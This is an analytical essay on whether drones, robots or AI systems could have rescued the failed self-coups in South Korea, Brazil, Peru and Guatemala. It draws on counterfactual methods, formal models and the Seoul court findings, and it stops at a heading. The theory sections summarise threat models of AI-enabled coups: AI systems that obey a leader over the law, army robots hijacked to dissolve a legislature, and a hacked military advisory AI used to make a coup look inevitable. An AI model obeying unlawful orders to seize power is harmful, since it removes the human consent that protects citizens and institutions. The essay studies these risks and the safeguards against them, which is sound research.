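# Would automated enforcement have let failed self-coups succeed? South Korea, Brazil, Peru and Guatemala

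## What a self-coup is, and how to ask whether machines would have changed the result

A self-coup is an attempt by a sitting head of government to take or keep power by unconstitutional means, for example by closing the legislature. Political scientists also use the Spanish word, *autogolpe*. Elected presidents made or planned such attempts in Guatemala in 1993, in Peru and Brazil in 2022, and in South Korea in 2024. All four failed, which is unusual for self-coups. In each case, some people in uniform held back at some point.

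That pattern feeds a public argument that a president would no longer need the consent of soldiers and police if drones, robots and AI-run systems could do their work, and that attempts like these four might then succeed. The argument is partly a forecast and partly a claim about the past. The claim about the past can be checked against court records, testimony and a good deal of comparative research.

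### Self-coups, military coups and gradual erosion

In a military coup, officers take power from the leader. In a December 2024 Asia Times article about South Korea, the political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, who compile a dataset of coups, give General Augusto Pinochet's 1973 overthrow of Salvador Allende in Chile as the standard example. In a self-coup, the leader breaks the law and targets other parts of the state, usually the courts or the parliament. *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*, a post on the constitutional law site Diritti Comparati, describes the aim as paralysing those institutions.

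Self-coups vary in how much force they take. The German research institute GIGA (2025), in its *GIGA Focus Asia* series, writes that they typically involve force or the threat of it. The political scientist Aurel Croissant, interviewed for OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025), says only that leaders often need it. Croissant's weaker claim seems right, because Chin and Wright also count Donald Trump's pressure on local officials and on his vice president after the 2020 election, which didn't require soldiers to occupy anything. Robots would be of little use to a leader who relies on that kind of pressure.

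Gradual erosion also differs from a self-coup. In *Not Too Unrealistic a Future of Liberal Democracy*, JongWon Lee describes elected leaders who keep the outward framework of democracy while corrupting its foundations, and he distinguishes this from South Korea's martial law, a sudden and violent seizure. *Incumbent takeovers*, which introduces a dataset on the subject, uses Viktor Orbán's expansion of power in Hungary as its example of incumbent-driven subversion. Legality is part of the distinction. Chin and Wright exclude the 2017 lifting of term limits for Evo Morales in Bolivia because the courts approved it. Gradual erosion does not depend on whether troops obey orders on a single night, so the question of whether machines could have replaced them hardly arises.

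Definitions of a self-coup differ. Zhu (2025), in *Leadership transitions and survival*, reserves the term "autocoup" for leaders who use extra-constitutional means to stay in office beyond the constitutional limit. Of the four attempts here, only Brazil's clearly fits that definition, because the other three presidents were trying to get rid of a hostile legislature in the middle of a term. But Brazil's attempt is hard to fit under Chin and Wright's definition, which requires a concrete, observable and illegal act, because the plan stopped before troops received any order. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois labels such events "conspiracy" in its coup data, separately from realized and unrealized coups.

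"Success" also needs a definition. Powell and Thyne, who keep a running list of coups, count a coup as successful if its leaders stay in control for seven days. An incumbent already controls the government, so in a self-coup he has to keep the extra power he has claimed, such as ruling without a parliament. Guatemala's president held on for about a week, close to the seven-day threshold, but his attempt is generally remembered as a failure. A better test for a self-coup is whether the leader still holds the new power once courts, legislators and commanders have had time to respond.

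### The four attempts and the four tasks

In Guatemala, President Jorge Serrano suspended parts of the constitution on 25 May 1993 and ordered Congress and the Supreme Court dissolved. The Constitutional Court ruled against him, the army eventually sided with the court, and Serrano left office on 1 June.

On 7 December 2022, hours before an impeachment vote, President Pedro Castillo of Peru announced that he was dissolving Congress and imposing a curfew. The armed forces and police declined to support him. Congress removed him the same day, and police detained him.

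Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election in October 2022 and then discussed with the heads of the armed forces a decree that would have kept him in power. The commanders of the army and the air force refused. Federal police later indicted him and 36 former associates (The Portugal News, 2025). The Supreme Court convicted him in September 2025.

In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent special forces and police to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got in and voted 190 to 0 against the decree. Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court upheld his impeachment the following April.

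These attempts involved, or would have involved, some mix of four tasks: securing the legislature so that it cannot meet, arresting opponents, controlling crowds, and controlling communications. The South Korean attempt involved all four. The decree, as quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*, banned the activities of the Assembly and the parties, banned rallies and demonstrations, and put all media under military control. GIGA reports that military intelligence units also had orders to detain election officials and prominent opposition legislators. The tasks should be considered separately because a machine that can watch a fence may be useless for finding a politician in hiding.

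### Three ways a task can fail

An enforcer is a soldier, police officer or guard who physically carries out an order against people or places. Willingness is an enforcer's readiness to carry out the order, as distinct from having the time, numbers or means to do it. Unwilling enforcers sometimes refuse outright, but perhaps more often they resort to foot-dragging, appearing to comply while acting too slowly or gently for the order to work.

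A task can also fail when everyone is willing but the helicopters are late, the unit is too small or nobody knows which doors to go to. It can fail even after the enforcers have done everything asked of them, if officials and the public do not accept the result. Judges may annul the decree, ministers may resign, banks and foreign governments may stop cooperating, and crowds may stay in the street.

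GIGA's account of the Seoul attempt contains all three. Troops mobilised late, which gave lawmakers time to enter the building. Some soldiers refused orders or stalled on purpose. Civilians blocked the way to the main hall, and legislators, including some from Yoon's own party, voted the decree down. GIGA nonetheless credits the failure to a single cause, the quick and united resistance of opposition parties and civil society. That may be correct, but the list alone cannot establish it. The causes are also hard to separate in practice, since people on the street cannot tell whether a battalion is late because of bad planning or because its commander deliberately took a longer route.

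The argument about machines depends on the binding constraint, which is the obstacle that stopped an attempt and would have stopped it even if any other obstacle had been removed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attempt needs all four tasks to work and officials to accept the outcome, and suppose (unrealistically) that these five things are independent. If each task has an 80 percent chance and acceptance has a 10 percent chance, the attempt succeeds about 4 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.04). Machines that performed every task flawlessly would raise the chance of success only to 10 percent.

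If we swap two of the figures, so that securing the legislature has a 10 percent chance and acceptance has an 80 percent chance, the starting odds are still 4 percent, but flawless machines would raise them to 80 percent. Low starting odds alone therefore don't show how much machines would have helped. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but officials may accept a closed parliament more readily when it is firmly closed. Chin and Wright find that most failed self-coups fail when military and party elites defect. Replacing the private at the gate with a machine would not stop a general from refusing to pass on an order.

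### Rules for a sound counterfactual

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Many historians distrust such claims, and E. H. Carr dismissed them as parlour games. *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon 1991) gives the standard reply in political science, which is that any claim that one thing caused another implies something about what would have happened without the cause. For example, the claim that reluctant soldiers saved South Korean democracy implies that eager soldiers would probably have ended it.

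Fearon argues that when nobody can run an experiment, an analyst can support a causal claim in only two ways, by comparing the case with other real cases or by imagining the same case without the supposed cause. Four failed self-coups, each with half a dozen possible causes, are too few to support a causal claim by comparison alone. Researchers usually avoid this problem by listing every cause that was present, which Fearon calls the "loading up" of explanatory factors, but such a list doesn't show which causes mattered.

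Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out criteria for reasoning carefully about how a case might have gone differently in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996, reissued in 2020). Levy (2015) revised and extended the list in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*. Three of the criteria are most relevant to machines.

A counterfactual should change only one thing, which Levy calls the minimal-rewrite rule. A missed shot at Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 is a small change, but a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a large one, because whatever made the country democratic would have changed a great deal else.

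**The rest of history has to stay the same, and the imagined change has to allow that.** The change must be compatible with the facts that the argument goes on to use, a condition the philosopher Nelson Goodman called cotenability. Levy gives an example about technology. The economic historian Robert Fogel tried to measure what railways had added to the American economy by imagining the country without them, and supposed that engineers would have developed the motor car instead. The social theorist Jon Elster pointed out that a country able to build cars would have been able to build railways. Imagining robots in Guatemala in 1993 raises the same problem. In a country with the batteries, sensors and networks to run them, nearly everyone would very likely have carried a camera phone, and Congress, the courts and the army would all have planned with the robots in mind.

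**Was the change possible at the time?** Levy and Fearon differ somewhat on this question. Levy wants a starting point that could easily have happened, and he excludes options that leaders passed over because they lacked the resources. Fearon does not accept "it could not have happened" as an objection by itself. The critic must also show what else would have been different and how that would have altered the outcome. The two positions are compatible in practice, because the things that kept a government from having a machine (money, industry, the state of the science) are usually the things that would also have had to be different.

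Levy argues that confidence in a counterfactual should fall as its chain of events gets longer, and warns that later events can push history back onto its old course. It is therefore easier to judge whether machines could have kept 190 lawmakers out of a hall in Seoul for one night than whether Yoon would still have been in power a year later. The lawmakers might have met somewhere else the next morning, and the Constitutional Court would still have ruled.

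### Which machines, and under whose control

Automated enforcement means that drones, robots or AI-run systems do enforcement tasks instead of people. The question "What if the president had had machines?" is too vague to answer without specifying which machines, and it has at least three versions.

The most modest version allows only machines that existed at the date of the attempt. That leaves very little for Guatemala, perhaps a cable-controlled bomb-disposal robot, but much more for South Korea in 2024. Levy's rule also requires that the government could have obtained the machine and used it. Only this version supports a claim about what could really have happened.

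Another version supposes that the machines in use in 2026 were available on the night of the attempt. For South Korea, this moves them back less than two years and requires changing few other facts. For Guatemala, it moves them back 33 years, and the cotenability problem is severe because such machines are hard to reconcile with the other facts of 1993. The exercise can show how a similar attempt might go today, which is what most people who raise the subject want to know.

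In the extreme version, full replacement, machines do every enforcement task at least as well as willing and competent soldiers would. No such machines existed at any of the four dates. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (Lebow 2000) separates "plausible world" counterfactuals from "miracle" ones, and full replacement is the second kind. Levy notes that miracle counterfactuals are still useful for working out what an argument implies. This one is most informative if the attempt would have failed even with perfect machines in place of every soldier. In that case, the willingness of enforcers was not the binding constraint, and weaker machines would probably not have rescued the attempt either. If the attempt would have succeeded, that shows only that enforcement mattered, not whether any real machine could have supplied it. The closest historical parallel is a substitute force of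 guards, foreign troops or mercenaries, which a leader uses because regular soldiers might refuse.

How much a person still decides is a separate question from how good the machine is. Under remote control, for example, a police officer at a screen steers a wheeled robot up to the entrance of a parliament building at night and personally decides each use of force. Under supervised autonomy, a drone patrols the building's fence by itself and follows anyone who climbs over, while an operator watches and can call it back. Under full autonomy, an official gives a system one instruction in the evening, to keep the building closed, and it locks doors and blocks people until morning with nobody approving or watching each step.

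The officer at the screen can still refuse, or steer badly on purpose. So can the drone operator, although one operator may replace a dozen guards. With the fully autonomous system, only the person who gives the instruction in the evening and the technicians who keep the system running can refuse.

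## Theory: why seizing power takes willing people, and what machines might change

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Its forecast depends on AI being fully autonomous. They argue that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, and because those people can refuse, no leader holds all the power himself. If AI systems could do their work, and a leader could make the systems loyal to himself alone, he could stage a coup without winning over any human supporters.

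### Machines loyal to one leader

Forethought describes several ways this could happen. In the one nearest to a self-coup, a country under threat from a rival buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. In the rush, the developers train the system to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so it carries out some of his illegal orders. In another, a legislature opposes the president's plans. He and a few senior officials have sole access to the best hacking tools, so he hacks into the army's robots, disables some, and uses the rest to impose martial law and disband the legislature. Yoon attempted something close to this in 2024, without the robots or the hacking.

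The conditions require AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that controls robots able to replace soldiers completely. Forethought judged these abilities to be far beyond the AI available when it published the report in April 2025. Most of the scenarios involving robots also require the armed forces to have deployed them widely before the coup. The report therefore addresses the full-replacement version of the counterfactual, and does not support the claim that Castillo or Yoon would have won with the drones of their day.

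Forethought points out that seizing power would not require automating the whole army, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. That condition matters because a few battalions can hold a parliament building and a television station, but they can't defeat the rest of an army that decides to fight. A leader with a small robot force would still depend on what the army's human majority did.

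*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is plotting to seize power. It describes how people could slowly lose influence over economies, cultures and states as AI replaces them in each. It identifies two checks that security forces place on a government. The government cannot antagonise its soldiers and police too much, since they could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations. The paper argues that automation would weaken both checks, and that AI surveillance might let a state shut down unrest before it put any pressure on the government. In Brazil, the army and air force commanders refused on behalf of whole services, while in Seoul some soldiers stalled on their own.

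*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point, that a dictator needs a coalition of supporters, and names the self-coup as one way someone might misuse an automated military. It refers readers to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for more, so it adds little independent support.

All three works rely on reasoning and invented scenarios, and their historical premise, that human reluctance has restrained leaders, is only partly right for self-coups. Chin and Wright write in Asia Times that around 80 percent of self-coups have succeeded. The leaders who succeeded either had human enforcers who went along or did not need any, so reluctance evidently fails as a check quite often. But a count of attempts leaves out presidents who never tried because they expected the army to refuse, and nobody knows how many there have been.

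### Why soldiers watch one another

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person has a reason to do what the others are doing and so acts on beliefs about what they will do. He offers this as an explanation of how a few battalions can prevail over many. He compiled a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Good Authority's review of the book, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, contrasts his view with two others: that a coup is like a battle, won by the side with more military power, or like an election, won by the side with more public support.

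A colonel who hears about a coup at midnight may have no strong opinion of the president. He mainly wants to know where the other colonels will stand by morning, because he could lose his career or his life if he ends up alone on the losing side. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that people on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup will work, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. So the colonel looks for signs of what everyone else believes. This is why plotters have often tried to seize the main radio station. There they can confidently announce to every unit that the coup has won, and each unit knows that the others have heard it too.

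Singh was writing about military coups, but in a self-coup the president starts with advantages that military plotters have to fight for. He can address the nation at any time, and he gives orders through the normal chain of command, where everyone expects everyone else to obey. His opponents need a public event that changes those expectations all at once. On this reading, besides settling a legal point, the Assembly's vote in Seoul and the Constitutional Court's ruling in Guatemala gave each officer a reason to think that other officers would stop obeying. This is an inference from the theory, and the officers may have reasoned differently.

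Machines could affect coordination in a way that a headcount doesn't capture. Take an invented army of ten battalions, each of which joins the president only if it expects at least five others to join. Two outcomes are stable: all ten join, or none does. If the president replaces four battalions with robots that always obey, the six human battalions can still all hold back, because each can count on only four others joining. If he replaces five, each remaining human battalion can count on five others, so they all join and the attempt is certain to succeed.

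The result depends on every commander believing that the robots work and will obey, and on commanders caring only about being on the winning side. An officer who thinks the order is criminal may refuse no matter how many others have joined. Seeing robots might even encourage him to refuse, since their use suggests that the president could not find enough soldiers.

Forethought uses similar reasoning. It argues that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same, and that coups often succeed by seeming inevitable. In one of its scenarios, which involves no robots, plotters hack an AI system that most military personnel consult for advice. They use it as earlier plotters used the radio station, to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

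A reviewer for Australian Outlook found Singh's case studies convincing but questioned the theory's assumption that both factions in an army care more about avoiding bloodshed among themselves than about their own interests and political beliefs. The reviewer was also less persuaded by the statistics, which use only two correlates, rank and past outcomes. Higher-ranking plotters may do better because they command more firepower. Robots make the first objection more serious, because soldiers who would never fire on their comrades may be ready to fire on a machine. A confrontation that two human units would have avoided could then turn into a fight.

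### The guardianship dilemma

Rulers also have reason to worry about whoever carries out their orders, because a force strong enough to protect a ruler is strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev examine it with a formal model of a ruler and a general in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015).

The ruler chooses a general and gives him military resources, *m*. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Afterwards, whoever is in charge faces a foreign or domestic threat of size *T* from outside the government. If the general and the ruler are equally competent, the general's force beats an opponent of size *n* with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*). The ruler's own defences have size 1.

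A loyal general receives *b*, his share of the benefits under the present ruler, provided that he beats the threat. A successful coup raises his share to 1, but he has to win the coup, pay its cost *c*, and then beat the same threat. He therefore stays loyal when

*b* × P(beats threat) ≥ P(coup succeeds) × P(beats threat) − *c*

For example, if *m* is 4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, a coup succeeds with probability 4/5, or 0.8. If the threat is small (*T* = 1), the general beats it with probability 0.8. Loyalty is worth 0.40 to him and a coup is worth 0.54, so he rebels. If the threat is large (*T* = 16), he beats it with probability 0.2. Loyalty is worth 0.10 and a coup only 0.06, so he stays loyal rather than seize a position he would probably soon lose.

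McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always find a combination of benefits and constraints that keeps the general loyal, though this sometimes makes the army less effective. The dilemma returns when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the danger may build an army able to turn on him, and one who underestimates it will have a loyal army that is too weak.

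Generals in the four self-coup countries withheld, delayed or withdrew their help rather than seizing power for themselves. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) examines a similar kind of disloyalty, in which an army fails to put down an uprising. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little motive to save the ruler. In his account, a competent army is loyal only when a radical movement threatens the whole elite. The theory is about dictators facing mass movements, so it applies to elected presidents only by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable because Serrano, Castillo, Bolsonaro and Yoon faced legislatures, courts or the winner of an election, and their armies could expect to go on much as before if the president lost.

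Somebody has to command and maintain robots, even though they appear to solve both problems by having no careers to protect and no wish to rule. In the terms of McMahon and Slantchev's model, that person is a general with a very large *m*, and unlike an ordinary general he has hardly any subordinates to persuade before he turns on the ruler. A president could keep the controls himself if he knew how to use them. If he divided them among several people, he would again need several people's consent. Forethought recommends dividing control in this way as a safeguard against coups, either by putting different officers in charge of different groups of machines or by requiring several officials to approve any order to a large group.

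### An illustrative calculation with six consents

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an attempt to close a parliament fails if any one of six people refuses the order: the defence minister, the army chief, the police chief, and three unit commanders whose troops are to hold the doors, arrest the opposition leaders and clear the street. Each agrees with probability 0.8.

If the six decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 0.26. If machines take over the three units' tasks and never fail, only three of the six still have to agree, and the chance rises to 0.51. If each machine works only nine times in ten, the chance is 0.51 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.37.

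Now suppose that all six people decide alike, perhaps because they are all watching the same court ruling on television. Either everyone agrees or everyone refuses, so the chance of success is 0.8. Replacing some of them with flawless machines leaves the chance at 0.8 as long as the attempt still needs at least one person's consent, because that person refuses whenever the others would have.

| | The people decide independently | The people decide alike |
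|---|---|---|
| Six human consents | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Three human consents, three flawless machines | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Three human consents, three machines that each work nine times in ten | 0.37 | 0.58 |

The 0.58 arises because, when people decide alike, replacing some of them with machines removes no real obstacle, and each unreliable machine adds a new way to fail. A president whose commanders all think the same way would therefore do better with soldiers than with robots that sometimes break down.

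Singh's theory suggests that officers decide largely alike, since each is guessing what the rest will do. That would place most real attempts nearer to the right-hand column, where machines help least. But machines may help more than the ten-battalion example suggests, because the calculation holds the 0.8 fixed, and a robot force that everyone believed in could raise it.

The calculation also gives too much weight to each refusal, because a president can dismiss a reluctant officer and promote a willing one. Foot-dragging falls between consent and refusal, and may defeat an attempt only if enough people do it.

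Even so, the example suggests where machines might have mattered. In Brazil, the plan stopped with the service chiefs, so machines at the level of the three units would not have helped unless Bolsonaro could command them without the chiefs. In Peru, the armed forces and the police declined on the same day, which looks more like one shared decision than separate ones. In Guatemala, the army as an institution came to side with the court. South Korea is the best candidate for the left-hand column, because the orders reached soldiers at the building, some of whom refused or stalled while others went ahead.

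### Objections to the argument

People still order, arm, repair and launch machines, so the need for consent moves to them. Forethought can answer this objection only under its demanding condition, that AI can do physical as well as intellectual work, because such an AI could do those jobs too. With less capable machines, a president still needs these people's consent, and how much that matters depends on how many people each machine needs. Suppose the three machine tasks in the example all depend on one maintenance chief, who also agrees with probability 0.8. The chance of success with flawless machines then falls from 0.51 to 0.41, still well above 0.26. A president can also vet fifty technicians for loyalty much more carefully than five thousand soldiers, though each technician can stop a larger part of the operation than a soldier could.

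Opponents could hack the machines or switch them off. Forethought mostly discusses hacking as a tool for the person seizing power, but opponents could exploit the same weakness. It warns that if AI systems design military machines in a hurry, most of the machines may share the same software, and a few flaws could then compromise most of them. A human army can't be disabled this way. Forethought also recommends a hard-coded remote off-switch under human control, alongside training AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. The off-switch would still depend on a willing person. It would have helped the South Korean Assembly only if someone other than Yoon had held it and used it that night.

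Other armed units might resist, and they would probably be strong enough to win as long as most of the army is human. But many officers who are willing to disobey a president's order may be unwilling to start a battle in the capital. Peru's commanders could defeat Castillo's plan by doing nothing, because Congress was free to meet and vote as long as nobody stopped it. If robots had been holding the Congress building, doing nothing would have helped Castillo, and his opponents would have had to persuade the same commanders to storm it. This seems to be the most important change that machines, even fairly limited ones, could make.

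Looking only at past attempts also misses that leaders with obedient machines would probably try more often. Forethought argues that many of them are opportunists who would act only if they were in a position to succeed. To continue with invented numbers, ten attempts with a 0.26 chance each produce 2.6 successes on average. Machines that raise the chance to 0.37 would make that 3.7, or 7.4 if leaders also tried twice as often. The number of attempts could therefore matter more than the odds of each one, and a finding that machines would have rescued none of the four presidents would not show that such machines are safe. The effect on the success rate is harder to guess, since leaders who relied on machines might also try with less political support than Yoon or Castillo had, and fail for that reason.

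### What theory cannot settle

Formal models can reach opposite conclusions from assumptions that all look reasonable. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue that rulers may deliberately appoint less competent deputies, because competent ones are better at recognizing when betrayal would benefit them. McMahon and Slantchev argue that a ruler does better to appoint competent officers and give them fewer resources. They also point out that in a model by Timothy Besley and James Robinson, the ruler keeps the army small enough that coups never happen, so the model cannot explain why they do. The models can still be useful, but because of these problems they can't supply the probabilities that the argument about machines depends on.

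Theory also can't establish whether a lack of willing people stopped a particular attempt. *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration* treats the military's self-restraint as seemingly the only thing that stopped Yoon. The South China Morning Post reported that people who had observed the country's earlier coups instead blamed poor planning and poor coordination between troops and police. Both accounts are compatible with everything Singh and Forethought say about coups in general, but they have very different implications for machines. A robot might have replaced a soldier who was holding back on purpose, but it would not have helped if Yoon's planners had sent it late to the wrong place. Choosing between the accounts requires knowing who received which order, when they received it, and what they did next.

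## South Korea 2024: court findings and testimony on what soldiers and police did

Two courts have examined the night of 3 December 2024 in detail, so South Korea has the fullest public record of the four cases. The Constitutional Court questioned 16 witnesses before it removed Yoon from office in April 2025, according to the judge Eungi Hong in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. The Seoul Central District Court tried him for insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison on 19 February 2026. Both courts found that Yoon sent troops to stop the National Assembly from functioning. Neither assessed whether more obedient soldiers would have succeeded, so any answer must rely on the orders, the recorded times of events and the testimony.

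### What the courts found

According to the Constitutional Court's ruling, as translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), Yoon told the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to send the army to the Assembly, and phoned the national police chief six times. He also told the army's Special Warfare Command, which runs the special forces, to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, because the lawmakers did not yet have a quorum.

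The judges said that the Assembly could vote promptly only because of "public resistance and the passive execution of duties by the military and police". Asia Business Daily's translation, *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, also uses the word "passive", so it isn't one translator's choice. The judges made the remark in passing, to explain why the quick collapse of martial law did not make Yoon's conduct less serious, and they did not say whether the soldiers or the citizens contributed more.

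The trial judges found that Yoon decided on 1 December, two days before the declaration, to take control of the Assembly, by force if necessary. They rejected the prosecutors' argument that he had spent about a year preparing, partly because the measures were too crude to have come from long planning, according to the summary of the judgment in Asia Business Daily's *"Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason" Yoon Suk Yeol Sentenced to Life*. Because Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun had no plan for withdrawing the troops, the judges also inferred that the two men meant to paralyse the Assembly for a considerable time. A plan made two days in advance would have had gaps even if every soldier had obeyed.

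Kim Yong-hyun received 30 years in prison, and the police chief, Cho Ji-ho, received 12. The court acquitted a retired colonel and a senior police official because prosecutors had not shown that either shared Yoon's purpose, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Following orders was not a sufficient defence. Asia Business Daily's *'Insurrection Ringleader' Yoon Gets Life in First Trial* reports that commanders on the spot were guilty if they at least implicitly recognised the orders as insurrection and still carried out core missions.

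None of these findings is final. The Seoul High Court will rule on Yoon's appeal on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*. The special counsel has again asked for the death penalty.

### The night by the clock

Most of the clock times come from two sources. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, by the legal scholar Yoomin Won (2025), describes officers who resisted. *On the day martial law was declared* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reconstructs the helicopter flights from a transcript of the crews' radio traffic, which the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun obtained through a lawmaker's office.

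| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law |
| 22:46 | A colonel refuses the first request for helicopters to enter Seoul's airspace (Won) |
| 22:55 | Helicopter crews prepare for immediate takeoff |
| 22:59 | The Capital Defense Command orders the helicopters to hold |
| 23:11 | The command clears them to enter Seoul |
| 23:40 | The first helicopters reach the Assembly (Won) |
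| 00:16 | Helicopters leave to fetch more troops |
| About 00:30 | Yoon phones the special forces commander about the quorum (the commander's testimony) |
| 00:54 | The second group of troops takes off from Icheon, south-east of Seoul |
| 01:02 | Lawmakers vote 190 to 0 to end martial law |
| 01:14 | The second group lands, and its helicopter leaves about three minutes later |
| About 04:30 | Yoon lifts martial law |

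Prosecutors counted about 1,600 soldiers and more than 3,000 police across all the sites. The trial court found that the special forces at the Assembly had orders to force out the people inside and keep others from entering. Troops from the Capital Defense Command, which protects Seoul, had orders to enter the grounds, and their commander intended them to guard the area around the main building.

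### Closing the Assembly

The police went furthest towards doing what Yoon wanted. According to the Constitutional Court, they completely blocked access to the National Assembly, so some lawmakers climbed the walls and others never got in. The blockade failed because 190 of the 300 members still reached the chamber. The police probably lacked the means to stop some of them, since a long wall is hard to watch in the dark. Some officers may also have chosen not to stop them. The court described both the police and the army as passive, but it did not say how many climbers the police could have stopped.

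Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled access to Seoul's airspace for the Capital Defense Command, refused the helicopters three times. Won writes that he refused because he could not get a clear reason for the flight. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* describes the event both as poor communication with an air controller and as justified disobedience. Both could be right. An officer applying a normal rule to an unexplained flight would have acted just like one who wanted to stop a self-coup. An automated clearance system with the same rule might also have held the helicopters, at least until someone with authority overrode it.

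Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to enter the Assembly and bring lawmakers out, but he told his troops to wait for instructions and not to cross the Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where the Assembly stands. *Who do the soldiers stand for?* (Wang, 2025) reports that Yoon's lawyers later asked Cho whether dragging the lawmakers out had been possible. Cho confirmed the order and said it was wrong to give orders that nobody could fulfil. Because their commander stalled, the soldiers under him never had to decide for themselves whether to obey.

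The special forces reached the building, and some broke windows to get in. Their commander, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, is the main witness to what Yoon wanted them to do next. He testified that Yoon phoned him at about 00:30, talked about the quorum, and told him to break down the door and drag people out if necessary (Lim, 2025, *Three commanders who took the stand as witnesses*).

Three days after the declaration, Kwak said in an interview that he had considered the order illegal and had not passed it on. But Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, a special forces officer at the Assembly, testified that he received an order to drag lawmakers out. Someone therefore passed it down, even if Kwak's account of his intentions is sincere. Kim Hyung-ki responded passively, in Won's words, and later testified that a soldier's duty to obey applies only to missions that defend the country and its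 people.

Three people have also been credited with keeping live ammunition from the soldiers, and all of them may have played a part. Kwak said in the same interview that he had told his units not to hand it out. The Diplomat credits a commander in the 1st Airborne Brigade, who kept the ammunition himself and told his troops to avoid contact with civilians. The trial judges counted Yoon's ban on carrying live ammunition in his favour at sentencing.

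If the ban came from the president, the restraint was part of the plan, and robots given the same instructions would have been under the same limit. If it came from the officers, it was a form of quiet resistance that might have been lost if robots had replaced them.

### Did 40 minutes decide the night?

A popular account credits a few field officers with the insurrection's failure. Wang writes that Colonel Kim Moon-sang's refusals delayed the helicopters for more than 40 minutes, and that the insurrection would probably have succeeded without such delays. Won and The Diplomat also put the delay at 40 minutes or more.

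The radio transcript supports a shorter delay. The helicopters held at 22:59 and received clearance 12 minutes later, at 23:11. Counting from Won's first refusal, at 22:46, the delay was 25 minutes. For it to reach 40 minutes, the refusals would also have to have caused delays before takeoff or after clearance. They may have caused some, but the crews were still preparing for takeoff at 22:55, and the later flight from Icheon took 20 minutes. If the first flight was about as long, the helicopters could hardly have landed before 23:15, even without the hold.

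The table shows how each version of the delay would have changed the arrivals, if everything else that night had run at the same pace.

| Delay removed | First troops land | Second group lands |
|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 23:40, 82 minutes before the vote | 01:14, 12 minutes after the vote |
| 12 minutes | 23:28, 94 minutes before | 01:02, in the same minute as the vote |
| 25 minutes | 23:15, 107 minutes before | 00:49, 13 minutes before |
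| 40 minutes | 23:00, 122 minutes before | 00:34, 28 minutes before |

Without the delay that the transcript supports, the second group would have arrived just as the lawmakers were voting. Those troops would have had time to act only if the longer estimates of the delay are right. They also lost time for reasons unrelated to airspace. At Icheon, one pilot asked whether the soldiers were still not boarding, and a crew member answered that they hadn't even approached the helicopter. Kang and Kim write that pilots had little time to prepare and that one crew member reported they had forgotten the flight log.

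Arriving earlier would have helped Yoon only if the soldiers had used the extra time. The first troops had 82 minutes before the vote, which required 151 of the 300 members. According to Kwak's testimony, Yoon still believed at 00:30 that the lawmakers lacked a quorum, and he gave the explicit order to drag people out only 32 minutes before the vote. If he is right, special forces spent roughly 50 minutes in or around a building that probably held too few lawmakers to end martial law, and they did not clear it. Yoon lost more time by giving that order late than he lost to the helicopters' delay in the air.

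An earlier landing might still have helped in another way. Just Security describes lawmakers and citizens barricading the entrances, and soldiers who arrived before the barricades went up could have held the doors from inside. This is the best argument that the delay mattered, although nobody has published a minute-by-minute record of who held which door.

Wang's counterfactual also breaks the rule that a sound counterfactual should change only one thing. He imagines that the helicopters arrive 40 minutes earlier, that Colonel Cho's soldiers cross the bridge, and that the special forces quickly drag the lawmakers out. If all of that had happened, the vote would very likely have failed. But that result would depend mostly on willing officers at three points in the operation, and only slightly on the 40 minutes.

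### Arresting opponents

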